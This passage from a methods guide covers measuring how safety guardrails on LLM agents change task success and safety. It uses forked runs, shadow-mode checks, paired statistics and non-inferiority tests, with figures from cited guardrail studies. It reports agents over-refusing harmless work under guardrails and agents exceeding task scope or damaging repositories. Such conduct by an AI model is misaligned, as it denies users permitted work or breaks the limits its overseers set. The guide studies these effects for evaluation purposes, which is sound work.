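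They calculate that, with typical variation, a team needs about nine full passes per arm to reliably detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. For two arms on 500 tasks, that is 9,000 and 36,000 runs.

A snapshot removes differences in the starting state if it is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easy it is to leave something out. They saved a test environment at 24 points and confirmed with a hash, a kind of fingerprint, that the restored data were identical. Then they continued from each point with a fixed script instead of a model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored version behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and when they failed 20% of the time, it did so at 20 of them. The snapshot had omitted the position of the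 random-number generator, and saving it too removed every difference.

Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, and the final scores never differed, so comparing copies or scores would not have exposed the fault. To know that the snapshot works, a team has to compare a restored run with the original step by step. Without that check, a comparison between two branches of the same restored copy is still valid, but the result may not apply to the original run.

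Replaying logged calls through a guardrail can reproduce its verdicts exactly, as it did for all 7,720 decisions that Sankar and colleagues checked. But the agent in an unguarded run never sees a denial, and it might have acted differently after the first call that the guardrail would have blocked. Logs of unguarded runs therefore give a good estimate of how many runs would be blocked at least once, but not of how many blocks each run would have.

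### When the guardrail is invisible until it fires

In the repository example, nobody tells the agent about the hook. Until the hook denies something, the model reads exactly what it would have read without it. Individual runs still differ by chance, but the two arms have the same distribution of runs up to the first block. Runs that never propose a forbidden call also end the same way on average in both arms, so they contribute nothing to the effect. Let $B$ be the event that a run reaches a call that the guardrail blocks, or would block if it were on. Then

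$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]=P(B)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid B]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid B]\big)$$

A guardrail affects results only in the runs where it blocks something. But the difference between separate guarded and unguarded arms also includes chance variation from all the other runs. Sankar and colleagues point out that their own arms could diverge before the guardrail denied anything.

A team can find $B$ in the unguarded arm by running the guardrail in shadow mode, where it records violations but rejects nothing. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) did this with rule-based guardrails on three benchmarks. On 50 airline tasks, the shadow-mode guardrail recorded at least one violation in 52% of GPT-4o's runs and 20% of GPT-5's.

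Many guardrails are visible to the agent from the start. The agent may read the rules in its prompt, find a tool missing, or reach its time limit because every check takes a few seconds. In a subtler case from Hong and colleagues, the guardrail needed an extra argument, such as the customer's ID, for 6 of the 16 airline tools, and adding it to the tools' descriptions could have changed how the agent behaved.

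In the unguarded arm, they therefore paused the run at each such call, went back to the point just before it, and showed the model the longer description. They used the model's answer only to check the rule, then resumed the run with the original call. Occasionally the model didn't make the same call again, which left 10% of GPT-5's airline runs without a verdict. The guarded arm still used the longer descriptions, so their comparison of success rates includes any effect of the extra arguments. The formula above doesn't hold for a guardrail like this, so a team has to run both arms from the start.

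### A fork, worked through

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of the outcome if one intervenes at a given point in the history, minus its expected value if the agent continues. The team estimates this advantage by forking the run at that point. For a block, the fork has to start just before the guardrail's verdict. In one branch, the scaffold returns the denial. In the other, it runs the call and returns the real output. Deleting the denial from the agent's history isn't enough, because the call still wouldn't have run. If the call was meant to move a file, for example, the file would still be in its old place.

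Both branches should start from the same restored copy with the same remaining budget, and each should run more than once. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also recommends a control that resamples the agent's decision and changes nothing else, to show how much the result varies by chance.

Suppose a team forks runs at mistaken blocks. With the blocks enforced, 60% of the runs succeed, and with them lifted, 72% do. If 15% of all runs meet such a block, the loss over all runs is

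$$0.15\times(0.72-0.60)=0.018$$

or 1.8 points. In 1,000 runs, 150 would meet a mistaken block. Of these, 90 would succeed with the block and 108 without it, so the guardrail's mistakes cost 18 finished tasks.

The result depends on several assumptions.

- Mistaken blocks have no effect on runs that never meet one.
- The forked runs are a fair sample of all runs that meet a mistaken block. If snapshots fail more often on complicated tasks, they aren't.
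- People labelled the blocks as mistaken without knowing how the branches ended.
- In the lifted branch, the team also lifted any later mistaken blocks and left the correct ones in force. If it lifted only the first, the 12 points measure that one block.
- The restored state is complete.
- The 15% comes from a mix of tasks like the one in real use.

The 1.8 points measure only the success lost to mistaken blocks. To estimate the guardrail's benefit, the team would have to fork runs at correct blocks and record harm instead of success.

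Branching requires far fewer runs than comparing separate arms. If about 70% of all runs succeed and the runs are independent, a team needs roughly 10,000 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.8 points. Matching the arms by task would lower that number somewhat. With branching, the team needs about 240 blocked runs, each continued once in each branch, for the same chance of detecting the 12-point gap between branches. It would get that many blocked runs from 1,600 guarded runs.

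The number of continuations each branch needs depends on the tasks. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to chosen points in simulated household and science tasks, kept only the replays that matched the original step by step, and tried each available option once. When they tried each option five times at 144 of these points, the best option changed at 4.2% of the household points and 8.3% of the science points, mostly where the options were nearly equal. If runs vary as much as those in SaaS-Bench, one continuation would be weak evidence about any single block, but an average over hundreds of blocks could still be sound.

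A team can't assume that the difference between guarded and unguarded runs in another system will hold in its own. In Canale and Soulis's simulation, one supervisor model needlessly replaced an action in 8 of 25 runs that were heading for success, but the success rate did not fall. Vasudev and colleagues' critic lowered one model's success rate by 26 points.

What happens after the alarm matters too. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) forked simulated robot runs at saved points, after checking that a restored run reproduced the original. Of 66 failed runs under one robot policy, 14 contained a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it simply continued. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised that number to 34. *RESCUE* then calculated whether stopping and restarting at a monitor's alarm would save effort overall. Conventional detection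 scores favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in all 15 comparisons of overall effort, restarting at their alarms failed to beat never intervening.

### The order of steps

1. Fix the model version, the scaffold, the prompts and the limits on steps, time and money, and change only the guardrail between arms. Hong and colleagues' medical-records test shows why. GPT-5 completed 67% of tasks with guarded tools, 59% with the same tools unguarded, and 64% with the benchmark's original, more general tools. Comparing the guarded arm with the original tools would have mixed the effect of the guardrail with that of the redesign. Alternating the arms also helps, because a hosted model can change during a long experiment.

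2. Check that the tasks are solvable under the policy, as Davidovich and colleagues did for Boundary-Bench. Canale and Soulis wrote a program that solved all 720 of the task instances they generated for this check, and confirmed that doing nothing failed every one. The second check catches tasks that an idle agent would pass. A team that skips this step may measure its policy instead of its agent: under Sankar and colleagues' read-only policy, success on one benchmark's harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of them needed to change something.

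3. Verify that the guardrail is active. Before the real runs, send a call that the guardrail must block and confirm that it had no effect. Send the same call in the unguarded arm and confirm that it ran. Without this check, a misconfigured hook looks like a guardrail with no side effects.

4. Include both harmless and risky tasks, and report them separately. None of the 300 medical-records tasks tested whether the agent would break a rule, so Hong and colleagues generated adversarial ones and ran a sample of 50. Without the guardrail, GPT-5 broke a rule in 23% of the ordinary tasks and 62% of the adversarial ones. A pooled rate would mostly reflect how many adversarial tasks the researchers could afford.

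5. Run two identical unguarded arms. The difference between them is pure noise, and an effect of the guardrail that is no larger deserves little trust. One pair can agree by luck, so several repeats are better. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 36% of the airline tasks without the guardrail and 48% with it. That looks like a big improvement, but it is 18 tasks against 24, and their test could not rule out chance.

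6. Keep unguarded risky runs in isolated copies with simulated effects. In Canale and Soulis's back office, a refund, a cancellation or an email changes only a data structure in memory. The copies should contain no working credentials and have no route to outside systems, since the purpose of this arm is to let harmful calls run.

Cost limits how many models and repeated runs a team can include in the comparison. Hong and colleagues say they tested few models and did little repetition partly because one pass through one of their benchmarks, with 50 to 300 tasks, cost about $80.

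### Separate arms in practice

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran a careful comparison of this kind in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* They restricted an agent's tools much as a filter that removes tools would, though they weren't testing a safety guardrail. One arm had all the agent's usual tools, a second had the command line and tools for reading files but no editing tools, and a third had only a tool that runs code. Such a restriction applies from the agent's first step, so there is no first block at which to fork the run, and only separate runs can measure the effect.

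The researchers tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 93 computing tasks and 100 tasks that required changes to real software, with three runs per task in each arm and about 3,500 runs in total. For the software tasks, each arm wrote its changes to a separate layer over the repository. The researchers deleted that layer before the next arm began, because an ordinary reset would have left behind files created by an earlier arm. Every run also had a new configuration folder, so no agent could read notes from a previous run. The researchers removed the repository's history, where an agent could have looked up the official fix, and added the scoring tests only after the agent had exited. They bypassed permission prompts and sandbox checks in all arms, so no other guardrail interfered.

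The one remaining connection between the arms was that the model providers reuse stored prompts across requests and charge less for them, so an earlier run could make a later one cheaper. The researchers found no way to turn this off, but they adjusted the costs for it. Their two significant savings also held when they priced every token at the full rate.

They also checked whether the restriction worked. Claude Code has a setting that disables tools, but Codex has no such setting for its editing tool, so they forbade its use with a sentence in the prompt. In an audit of 110 Codex logs from the software tasks, they found 344 uses of the editing tool in the unrestricted arm, 7 in the command-line arm and 4 in the code-only arm. These counts suggest that the restriction mostly worked, though they would miss an agent that broke it in some other way.

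Yang and colleagues averaged the three runs of each task in each arm, then subtracted one arm's average from the other's, task by task. This removes the large differences in cost between easy and hard tasks, and it made several results significant that otherwise were not. The table compares the code-only arm with the cheaper of the other two.

| Tasks and agent | Change in success rate (points) | Change in cost |
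|---|---|---|
| Computing, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computing, Codex CLI | +2.5 | −6.7% (within noise) |
| Software changes, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (within noise) |
| Software changes, Codex CLI | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in success is distinguishable from chance. The researchers conclude that the restriction changes the cost but not the answer. That is a little too strong, because with about 100 tasks per row they could easily have missed a loss of one or two points, about the size of the loss in the fork example.

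For Claude Code on software changes, the extra cost was 14.4% across all tasks but 4.1% on the tasks that every arm usually passed. Most of the added spending was therefore on tasks that at least one arm usually failed, and a team that compared only successful runs would have missed most of it.

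## Calculating the effect and its uncertainty

Once a team has run both arms, it can estimate the guardrail's effect by subtracting one success rate from the other. The estimate will differ from the true effect because the team tried a limited number of tasks a limited number of times, so it also has to calculate how large the error could be.

Dai and Wang's test of AgentGuard is a good worked example because they published counts, intervals and a task-by-task comparison. AgentGuard is a set of 15 written rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task asks for it. The agent loads the rules that fit the work it is about to do. The rules don't block any actions, and the agent has the same tools and permissions with or without them. Because the rules can change a run from its first step, the comparison needs separate runs for each case.

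Dai and Wang derived the rules from 461 documented failures on 282 coding tasks, then tested them on 100 other tasks. Each test task combines ordinary work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times in each arm.

| Outcome | Without AgentGuard (300 runs) | With AgentGuard (300 runs) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
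|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal run | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) | −42.3 | −51.7 to −33.0 |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) | +37.7 | +28.3 to +47.0 |
| All harmless work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) | −7.0 | −17.0 to +3.0 |
| Over-refusal | 0 (0%) | 58 (19.3%) | +19.3 | +12.7 to +26.7 |
| Full success | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) | +13.3 | +5.3 to +21.7 |

A run is abnormal if the agent exceeds the task's scope, damages the repository or its environment, recovers unsafely from an error, or makes claims without evidence. A run is a full success only if the agent avoids all abnormal behaviour, responds correctly to the planted problem, and completes all the harmless work that was still possible.

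AgentGuard raised the average cost of a run slightly, from $0.158 to $0.162. Dividing by the rate of full success gives a cost per fully successful run of about $0.73 without AgentGuard and $0.46 with it.

### Comparing the arms task by task

Some tasks are hard with or without a guardrail, so it is better to compare the arms within each task. Let $Y_{ik}(1)$ be the result of the $k$-th guarded run of task $i$, and $Y_{ik}(0)$ the result of the $k$-th unguarded run. The difference for that task, and the average over all 100 tasks, are

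$$d_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}Y_{ik}(1)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}Y_{ik}(0)\qquad\qquad \hat{\tau}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}d_i$$

If the agent completes a task's harmless work in two of three unguarded runs and one of three guarded runs, then $d_i=-1/3$. Averaging these differences gives the same −7.0 points as subtracting the two overall rates. Only the uncertainty changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why. If $A$ and $B$ are a task's scores in the two arms,

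$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The same tasks are usually hard in both arms. When they are, the last term is positive, and pairing makes the estimate more precise without extra runs.

Dai and Wang also counted how many tasks had abnormal runs in each arm.

| | No abnormal run with AgentGuard | At least one with AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormal run without AgentGuard | 23 tasks | 3 tasks |
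| At least one without AgentGuard | 41 tasks | 33 tasks |

In this comparison, 56 tasks had the same result in both arms, so only the other 44 are evidence of whether AgentGuard helps or harms. If AgentGuard had no effect, about half of those 44 should favor each arm, and a split at least as uneven as 41 to 3 would occur by chance only about twice in a billion experiments. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

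The number of tasks with an abnormal run fell by 38, from 74 to 36. The 95% interval for that drop is about 27 to 49 tasks with pairing and 25 to 51 without it.

The choice among versions of McNemar's test makes no difference here, but it can matter when few pairs disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions are noticeably worse than other versions at detecting real differences. Software often uses these two versions, so a team with a borderline result should check which version it ran.

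The table above also discards information, because it counts a task with three abnormal runs in one arm and one in the other the same as a task with three in both. The averages $d_i$ keep that difference, so they are a better basis for the main estimate.

The differences on each task can also show that one task produced most of the effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on average and by 0.300 on a single task. That task adds 0.060 to the average, so the other configuration was slightly ahead across the remaining four. The author then ran every task three times and averaged the repeats, which still left only five paired observations.

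### Why 300 runs are not 300 independent observations

The formula for the error of a simple percentage assumes that each run is an independent observation. Three runs of one task aren't independent, because they share the same instructions, files and planted problem.

AgentGuard's unguarded arm had three runs of each of 100 tasks, and 69% of the runs were abnormal. If every run had an independent 69% chance of being abnormal, a task would avoid abnormal behaviour in all three runs with probability $0.31^3$, or 3%, and about 97 tasks would have at least one abnormal run. Only 74 did, and 207 of their 222 runs were abnormal. Whether a run went wrong therefore depended mostly on the task, so the second and third runs added little information.

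The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. The counts above imply that $\rho$ was between about 0.77 and 0.88 in the unguarded arm. With $m$ runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

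$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For three runs and $\rho=0.77$, the design effect is 2.54, so the 300 unguarded runs give about as much information on the rate of abnormal behaviour as 118 independent runs.

Other agents are less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and multi-step reasoning. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. One of the confidence interval formulas they recommend nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, which makes the interval too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks.

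### Resampling whole tasks

Dai and Wang calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data to estimate how much a result would vary. Each draw has to take a whole task, with all its runs, to preserve the dependence between runs.

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the experiment, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
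2. Keep all six runs of every drawn task together, three from each arm.
3. Calculate the difference between the arms in this new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing individual runs would treat three nearly identical results as separate evidence. For harmless work, assuming all 600 runs are independent gives an interval of about −15 to +1, which nearly excludes zero. Dai and Wang's interval, −17 to +3, is a quarter wider. It would be even wider without pairing, because pairing removes some of the variation that the dependence between runs adds.

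*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this kind of resampling from a table with one row per run. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, because the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{100}$ gives nearly the same answer.

Dai and Wang used a paired randomisation test to check whether an effect could be due to chance. If the guardrail did nothing, swapping the labels "guarded" and "unguarded" on any task would make no difference, so the test calculates how often random swaps would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This probability, the p-value, was 0.0022 for the rise in full success and 0.199 for the fall in harmless work. Testing five outcomes raises the chance of a false finding. Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's software also includes, adjusts for this, and the corrected p-value for full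 success is still below 0.01.

### "No significant loss" does not mean "no loss"

Dai and Wang overstate their result for harmless work when they say it provides "no evidence of a systematic reduction". The best estimate is that AgentGuard made the agent complete 21 fewer runs out of 300. The interval includes zero, but also a drop of 17 percentage points, which would be more than a third of the harmless work that the unguarded agent completed.

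An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. A small or noisy experiment will rarely contradict it, so a team that treats "not significant" as "harmless" will approve more guardrails if it tests them less carefully.

A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption. The team first decides on the largest loss it would accept, $\Delta$. In the notation of *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), where $d$ is the true difference, the test compares

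$$H_0: d\le-\Delta\qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: d>-\Delta$$

The team assumes the loss is unacceptable until the data contradict that. The equivalent rule for medical trials is that the lower end of the confidence interval must lie above the limit (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*).

With a tolerance of five points, AgentGuard passes the test only if the lower end of its interval is above −5. The lower end is −17, so AgentGuard fails. This doesn't prove that the loss exceeds five points, because the interval also includes smaller losses and gains of up to three points. The experiment is too small to determine whether the loss is within the tolerance.

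Medical researchers make the same mistake. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles and found that seven had claimed non-inferiority after a test for a difference gave a non-significant result.

A loss can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models to measure how different scaffolds affect results on safety benchmarks. Gringras decided in advance to treat changes within two points as equivalent. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The sample was large enough to show clearly that this loss was greater than zero and smaller than two points.

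But an average can hide large effects. On one benchmark, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A team that uses one model for one kind of work needs to apply the test to that combination.

The team should write down the tolerance before it sees any results, because otherwise it can choose one that its guardrail happens to meet. The right tolerance depends on the value of the lost work. A team might accept a loss of five points on drafting documentation and none on processing refunds.

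### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose each task runs once in each arm and succeeds or fails. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which the two arms disagree, and $\delta$ the difference in success rates that the team wants to detect. For McNemar's test at the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

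pairs. Medical researchers plan studies with the same formula, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, which compared two screening methods.

Suppose 10% of pairs disagree and the team wants to detect a two-point difference, such as when a guardrail rescues 4% of tasks and ruins 6%. With $q=0.10$ and $\delta=0.02$, the formula gives about 1,960 pairs, or 3,920 runs. Detecting a five-point difference at the same rate of disagreement takes about 310 pairs.

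A 10% disagreement rate is optimistic for coding agents. The variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies that two runs of the same agent under the same conditions have different outcomes on about 23% of tasks. At that rate, detecting a two-point difference takes about 4,500 pairs of runs, or nine passes over their 500 tasks, which is the number of passes they recommend. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies to those tasks and not to new ones.

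The non-inferiority test also needs about 1,960 pairs to show that the loss is below two percentage points, if the guardrail truly has no effect and outcomes differ in 10% of pairs.

For experiments with several runs per task, Miller gives a more general formula. It separates the variation between tasks, $\omega^2$, from the variation between runs in each arm, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, with $K_A$ and $K_B$ runs per task:

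$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Repeating runs shrinks only the last two terms in the brackets, so adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, and running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

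By the same reasoning, the experiment could measure AgentGuard's effect on harmless work only roughly. The published interval implies a standard error of about 5.1 points, so Dai and Wang had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it was 14 points or more. Even if AgentGuard caused no loss, showing that the loss was under five points would take about 820 tasks, with three runs per arm. If the true loss is seven points, no number of tasks will make AgentGuard pass that test, because the loss exceeds five points.

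### Two other reports of little or no cost

RAIL Guard scores an agent's proposed tool calls before they run, and it can block a call or have the agent revise its plan. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested it with four models on 400 scenarios. The checks alone cut the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, and adding revision cut it to 7.1%. Task completion was 70.2% without a guardrail, 70.8% with the checks, and 71.3% with both. They describe this as "zero impact on task completion" but don't give a confidence interval or say how large a change they would count as zero impact.

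The missing interval can be estimated from the reported results. Every unsafe rate reported for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that 250 of the 400 scenarios are unsafe and 150 are harmless. With four models, that makes 600 harmless runs per arm. If those runs are independent, the 95% interval for the change from 70.2% to 70.8% is about −4.6 to +5.8 points. RAIL Guard would therefore narrowly meet a tolerance of a five-point drop but not a two-point drop. The true interval could be wider or narrower because all four models attempted the same scenarios in both arms.

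The paper's results also call for caution because one of its charts puts task completion at 34–38%, about half the rate in the text, without explaining the difference. The abstract also reports "no significant utility loss (p=0.177)", but that test compares two ways of repairing text answers. It didn't involve agents or include an unguarded arm.

MAS-Guard checks messages and tool calls in systems of one or more agents. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested it on six benchmarks with three agent models. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 4.8%, while the score on 1,850 harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. They required the guarded score on harmless tasks to be no lower than the bottom of the unguarded score's 95% interval, and all three models met this criterion.

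This criterion resembles a non-inferiority test, but its tolerance depends on the amount of data. On all 1,850 tasks, the unguarded interval is ±2.1 points, so a guardrail can lose up to 2.1 points and still pass. On the benchmark with 99 harmless tasks, it can lose up to 8.8. Testing on fewer tasks therefore makes the criterion easier to meet. The criterion also ignores the uncertainty in the guarded score, so a guardrail whose true loss equals the tolerance will pass about half the time.

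The table below shows the results of the same test for all three guardrails. The intervals for RAIL Guard and MAS-Guard are rough calculations from the published figures and ignore pairing.

| Guardrail and agent | Change in harmless work (points) | 95% interval | Within 5 points? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.0 | −17.0 to +3.0 | Not shown | Not shown |
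| RAIL Guard checks, four models | +0.6 | −4.6 to +5.8 | Yes, narrowly | Not shown |
| MAS-Guard, GPT-5.6-Terra | −1.6 | −4.6 to +1.4 | Yes, narrowly | Not shown |
| MAS-Guard, Muse-Glimmer-30B | −0.5 | −3.5 to +2.5 | Yes | Not shown |
| MAS-Guard, Grok-4.3 | −0.6 | −3.6 to +2.4 | Yes | Not shown |

The data support MAS-Guard's claim of a small performance loss fairly well, but RAIL Guard's claim of no loss is stronger than its data justify. A paired analysis of the original runs might narrow some of these intervals enough to meet the two-point tolerance.

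### Attributing the effect run by run

Dai and Wang's three reviewers also read each of the 300 guarded runs and judged what AgentGuard had changed compared with the unguarded agent.

| Judged effect of AgentGuard | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some harmless work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Harmless work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Safety loss only | 6 |
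| Safety loss and harmless work lost | 1 |

These judgements give a net safety gain of 122 runs (129 gains minus 7 losses). The guarded arm had 127 fewer abnormal runs than the unguarded arm, so the two methods nearly agree. Attributing a single run's outcome to the guardrail is usually unreliable, because nobody can observe the same run without it. The attribution is more credible here because, on tasks where the unguarded agent ever misbehaved, it misbehaved in 93% of runs.

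The two methods give different estimates of how much AgentGuard reduced harmless work. The reviewers found that it caused a loss in 55 runs, but the number of runs with all harmless work completed fell by only 21. One possible reason is that the unguarded agent would have failed to finish the harmless work in some of those 55 runs anyway, since it finished this work in only 49% of its own runs. Another is that AgentGuard helped the agent finish harmless work in other runs, and the reviewers had no category for that kind of help. The 21 is the better estimate of the net loss, but engineers can still examine the 55 runs to find rules that make the agent give up.

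### Errors that the intervals leave out

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in which tasks the researchers used and how the runs went, not bias in the scoring. Dai and Wang's reviewers could tell which runs had AgentGuard, because its rules appeared in the logs. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical research, concludes that trials probably overestimate benefits when the people who assess outcomes know who received the treatment.

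The count of zero over-refusals in the unguarded arm is especially questionable. The agent left harmless work unfinished in 153 of those runs, and the reviewers attributed none of them to needless refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 may never refuse needlessly on such tasks, or the reviewers may have looked harder for refusals when they saw rules that could cause them. If the reviewers did, the increase of 19.3 points is too large. Removing the rules from the logs before review would have reduced this risk, although the agent's messages might still have mentioned them.

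The results also come from one small model working in copies of a single code repository. Resampling tasks can't show how the effect would vary with a stronger model or another codebase. The test tasks came from a collection in which coding agents had already failed, so the unguarded agent probably looks worse than it would on ordinary work.

Finally, every task contained a planted problem, so the experiment did not measure how AgentGuard affects tasks with nothing wrong in them. On those tasks, the agent might ignore the rules and lose nothing, or it might abandon safe work with no safety gain to offset the loss. Most tasks in real use may be like that, so a team would have to adjust the results for how rare risky tasks are.

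## Finding which part of a guardrail helps or harms

Comparing guarded and unguarded runs measures only the guardrail's overall effect. If success falls by four points, the team still has to work out what to change. The loss could come from several things the team can change separately: the verdict, the wording of the denial, the time and computation the check uses, or the next steps left to the agent.

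### One arm for each part

To separate the effects of a guardrail's parts, a team can add test arms between the unguarded agent and the full guardrail, with each arm adding one thing to the previous one.

| Arm | What it adds | What the change from the previous arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | | |
| Shadow check | The check runs, but every call goes through | Delay and added computation |
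| Bare denial | The scaffold enforces the verdict | The verdict |
| Denial with feedback | The denial names the rule and what would satisfy it | The message |
| Feedback and a way out | The agent can hand the problem to a person | The way out |

If $\bar Y_0$ to $\bar Y_4$ are the average results in these arms, the total effect is the sum of the steps:

$$\bar Y_4-\bar Y_0=(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0)+(\bar Y_2-\bar Y_1)+(\bar Y_3-\bar Y_2)+(\bar Y_4-\bar Y_3)$$

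The steps always add up to the total effect, but the share credited to each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. A way out might help a lot when added to a bare denial and hardly at all when added to good feedback, because good feedback also tells the agent what to do next. A team that suspects this can add an arm with a bare denial and a way out but no feedback.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested the parts of a related kind of check separately. Their software adds a notice to any tool result that looks wrong, such as a negative price. The notice includes a diagnosis of the problem and a list of tools that the agent could use to recover, but it doesn't block anything. On 80 workflows with injected faults, it raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools and returned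 when they restored it. A general warning worked as well as the specific diagnosis, and the position of the notice made no detectable difference. The gain also persisted when the agents had a larger reasoning budget. A developer who had only compared results with and without the notice might have tried to improve the diagnosis, which contributed little.

### The verdict and the message in LeanGuard

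Sankar and colleagues ran three of the arms in the table: unguarded, bare denial and denial with feedback. Their guardrail, LeanGuard, checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that LeanGuard admits only calls that the written policy allows. The feedback named the rule that the call broke and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench once per arm.

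| Model | Unguarded | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Enforcing the verdict with a bare denial therefore lowered task success by 3.8 points (p = 0.007), while enforcing it with feedback lowered task success by 1.8 points (p = 0.21). Only the first loss is statistically significant. Testing whether feedback helped requires comparing the two guarded arms directly, which gives p = 0.13, so the 2.0-point difference between them could be chance. For the guardrail with feedback, the p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval of roughly −4.6 to +1.0 points. In a non-inferiority test, that guardrail would narrowly pass with a tolerance of five points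 and fail with a tolerance of two.

The agents' behavior after a denial is stronger evidence that the message mattered. Blocked calls fell from 983 with bare denials to 719 with feedback. Agents repeated the same call and got the same denial 30% of the time after a bare denial, compared with 22% with feedback. This supports Joshi's view that a bare "denied" encourages retries, at least for these fairly small models. An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement, for instance by getting the customer's confirmation, and then completed the action. Recovered actions rose from 34 with bare denials to 48 with feedback, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions (p = 0.02).

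Recoveries explain only part of the gain in success. The agents solved 28 more runs with feedback than with bare denials, but only ten more runs that contained a recovered action (35 versus 25). In some of the other 18, the agent may have read the hint and sensibly done something else, and some are probably luck.

Luck probably also explains the largest model's result. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with feedback than with a bare denial, solving 43 tasks only in the bare-denial arm and 30 only in the feedback arm. In 35 of those 43 reversals, the agent in the feedback arm was never denied anything, so feedback can't have caused the failure. Without the tasks on which neither arm met a denial, the counts fall to 13 and 9, a difference well within noise. This check is useful, but Sankar and colleagues report it only for the model that did worse. Some of the other four models' gains must also come from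 runs without a denial, and the same check would show how many.

The average also doesn't show where the loss occurred. Retail success fell from 73.9% to 65.3% with bare denials, and feedback raised it only to 66.0%. With feedback, airline and telecom success was slightly above the unguarded level. Retail success also fell in a repeat with Qwen3.5-4B, which used four runs per task on 100 tasks. The drop there was 11.9 points under LeanGuard with feedback.

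One possible reason is a retail rule that is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. It limits how often an agent may modify an order, and it stopped 158 calls across the two guarded arms. If a task needs a modification that the rule blocks, the agent can't complete it, whatever hint it gets. Sankar and colleagues didn't run an arm without this rule, so we don't know how much of the loss, if any, it caused.

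### Blocks that a better message can't fix

Sankar and colleagues also sorted the 1,613 policy denials in the two guarded arms by what would have fixed the call.

| What the call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
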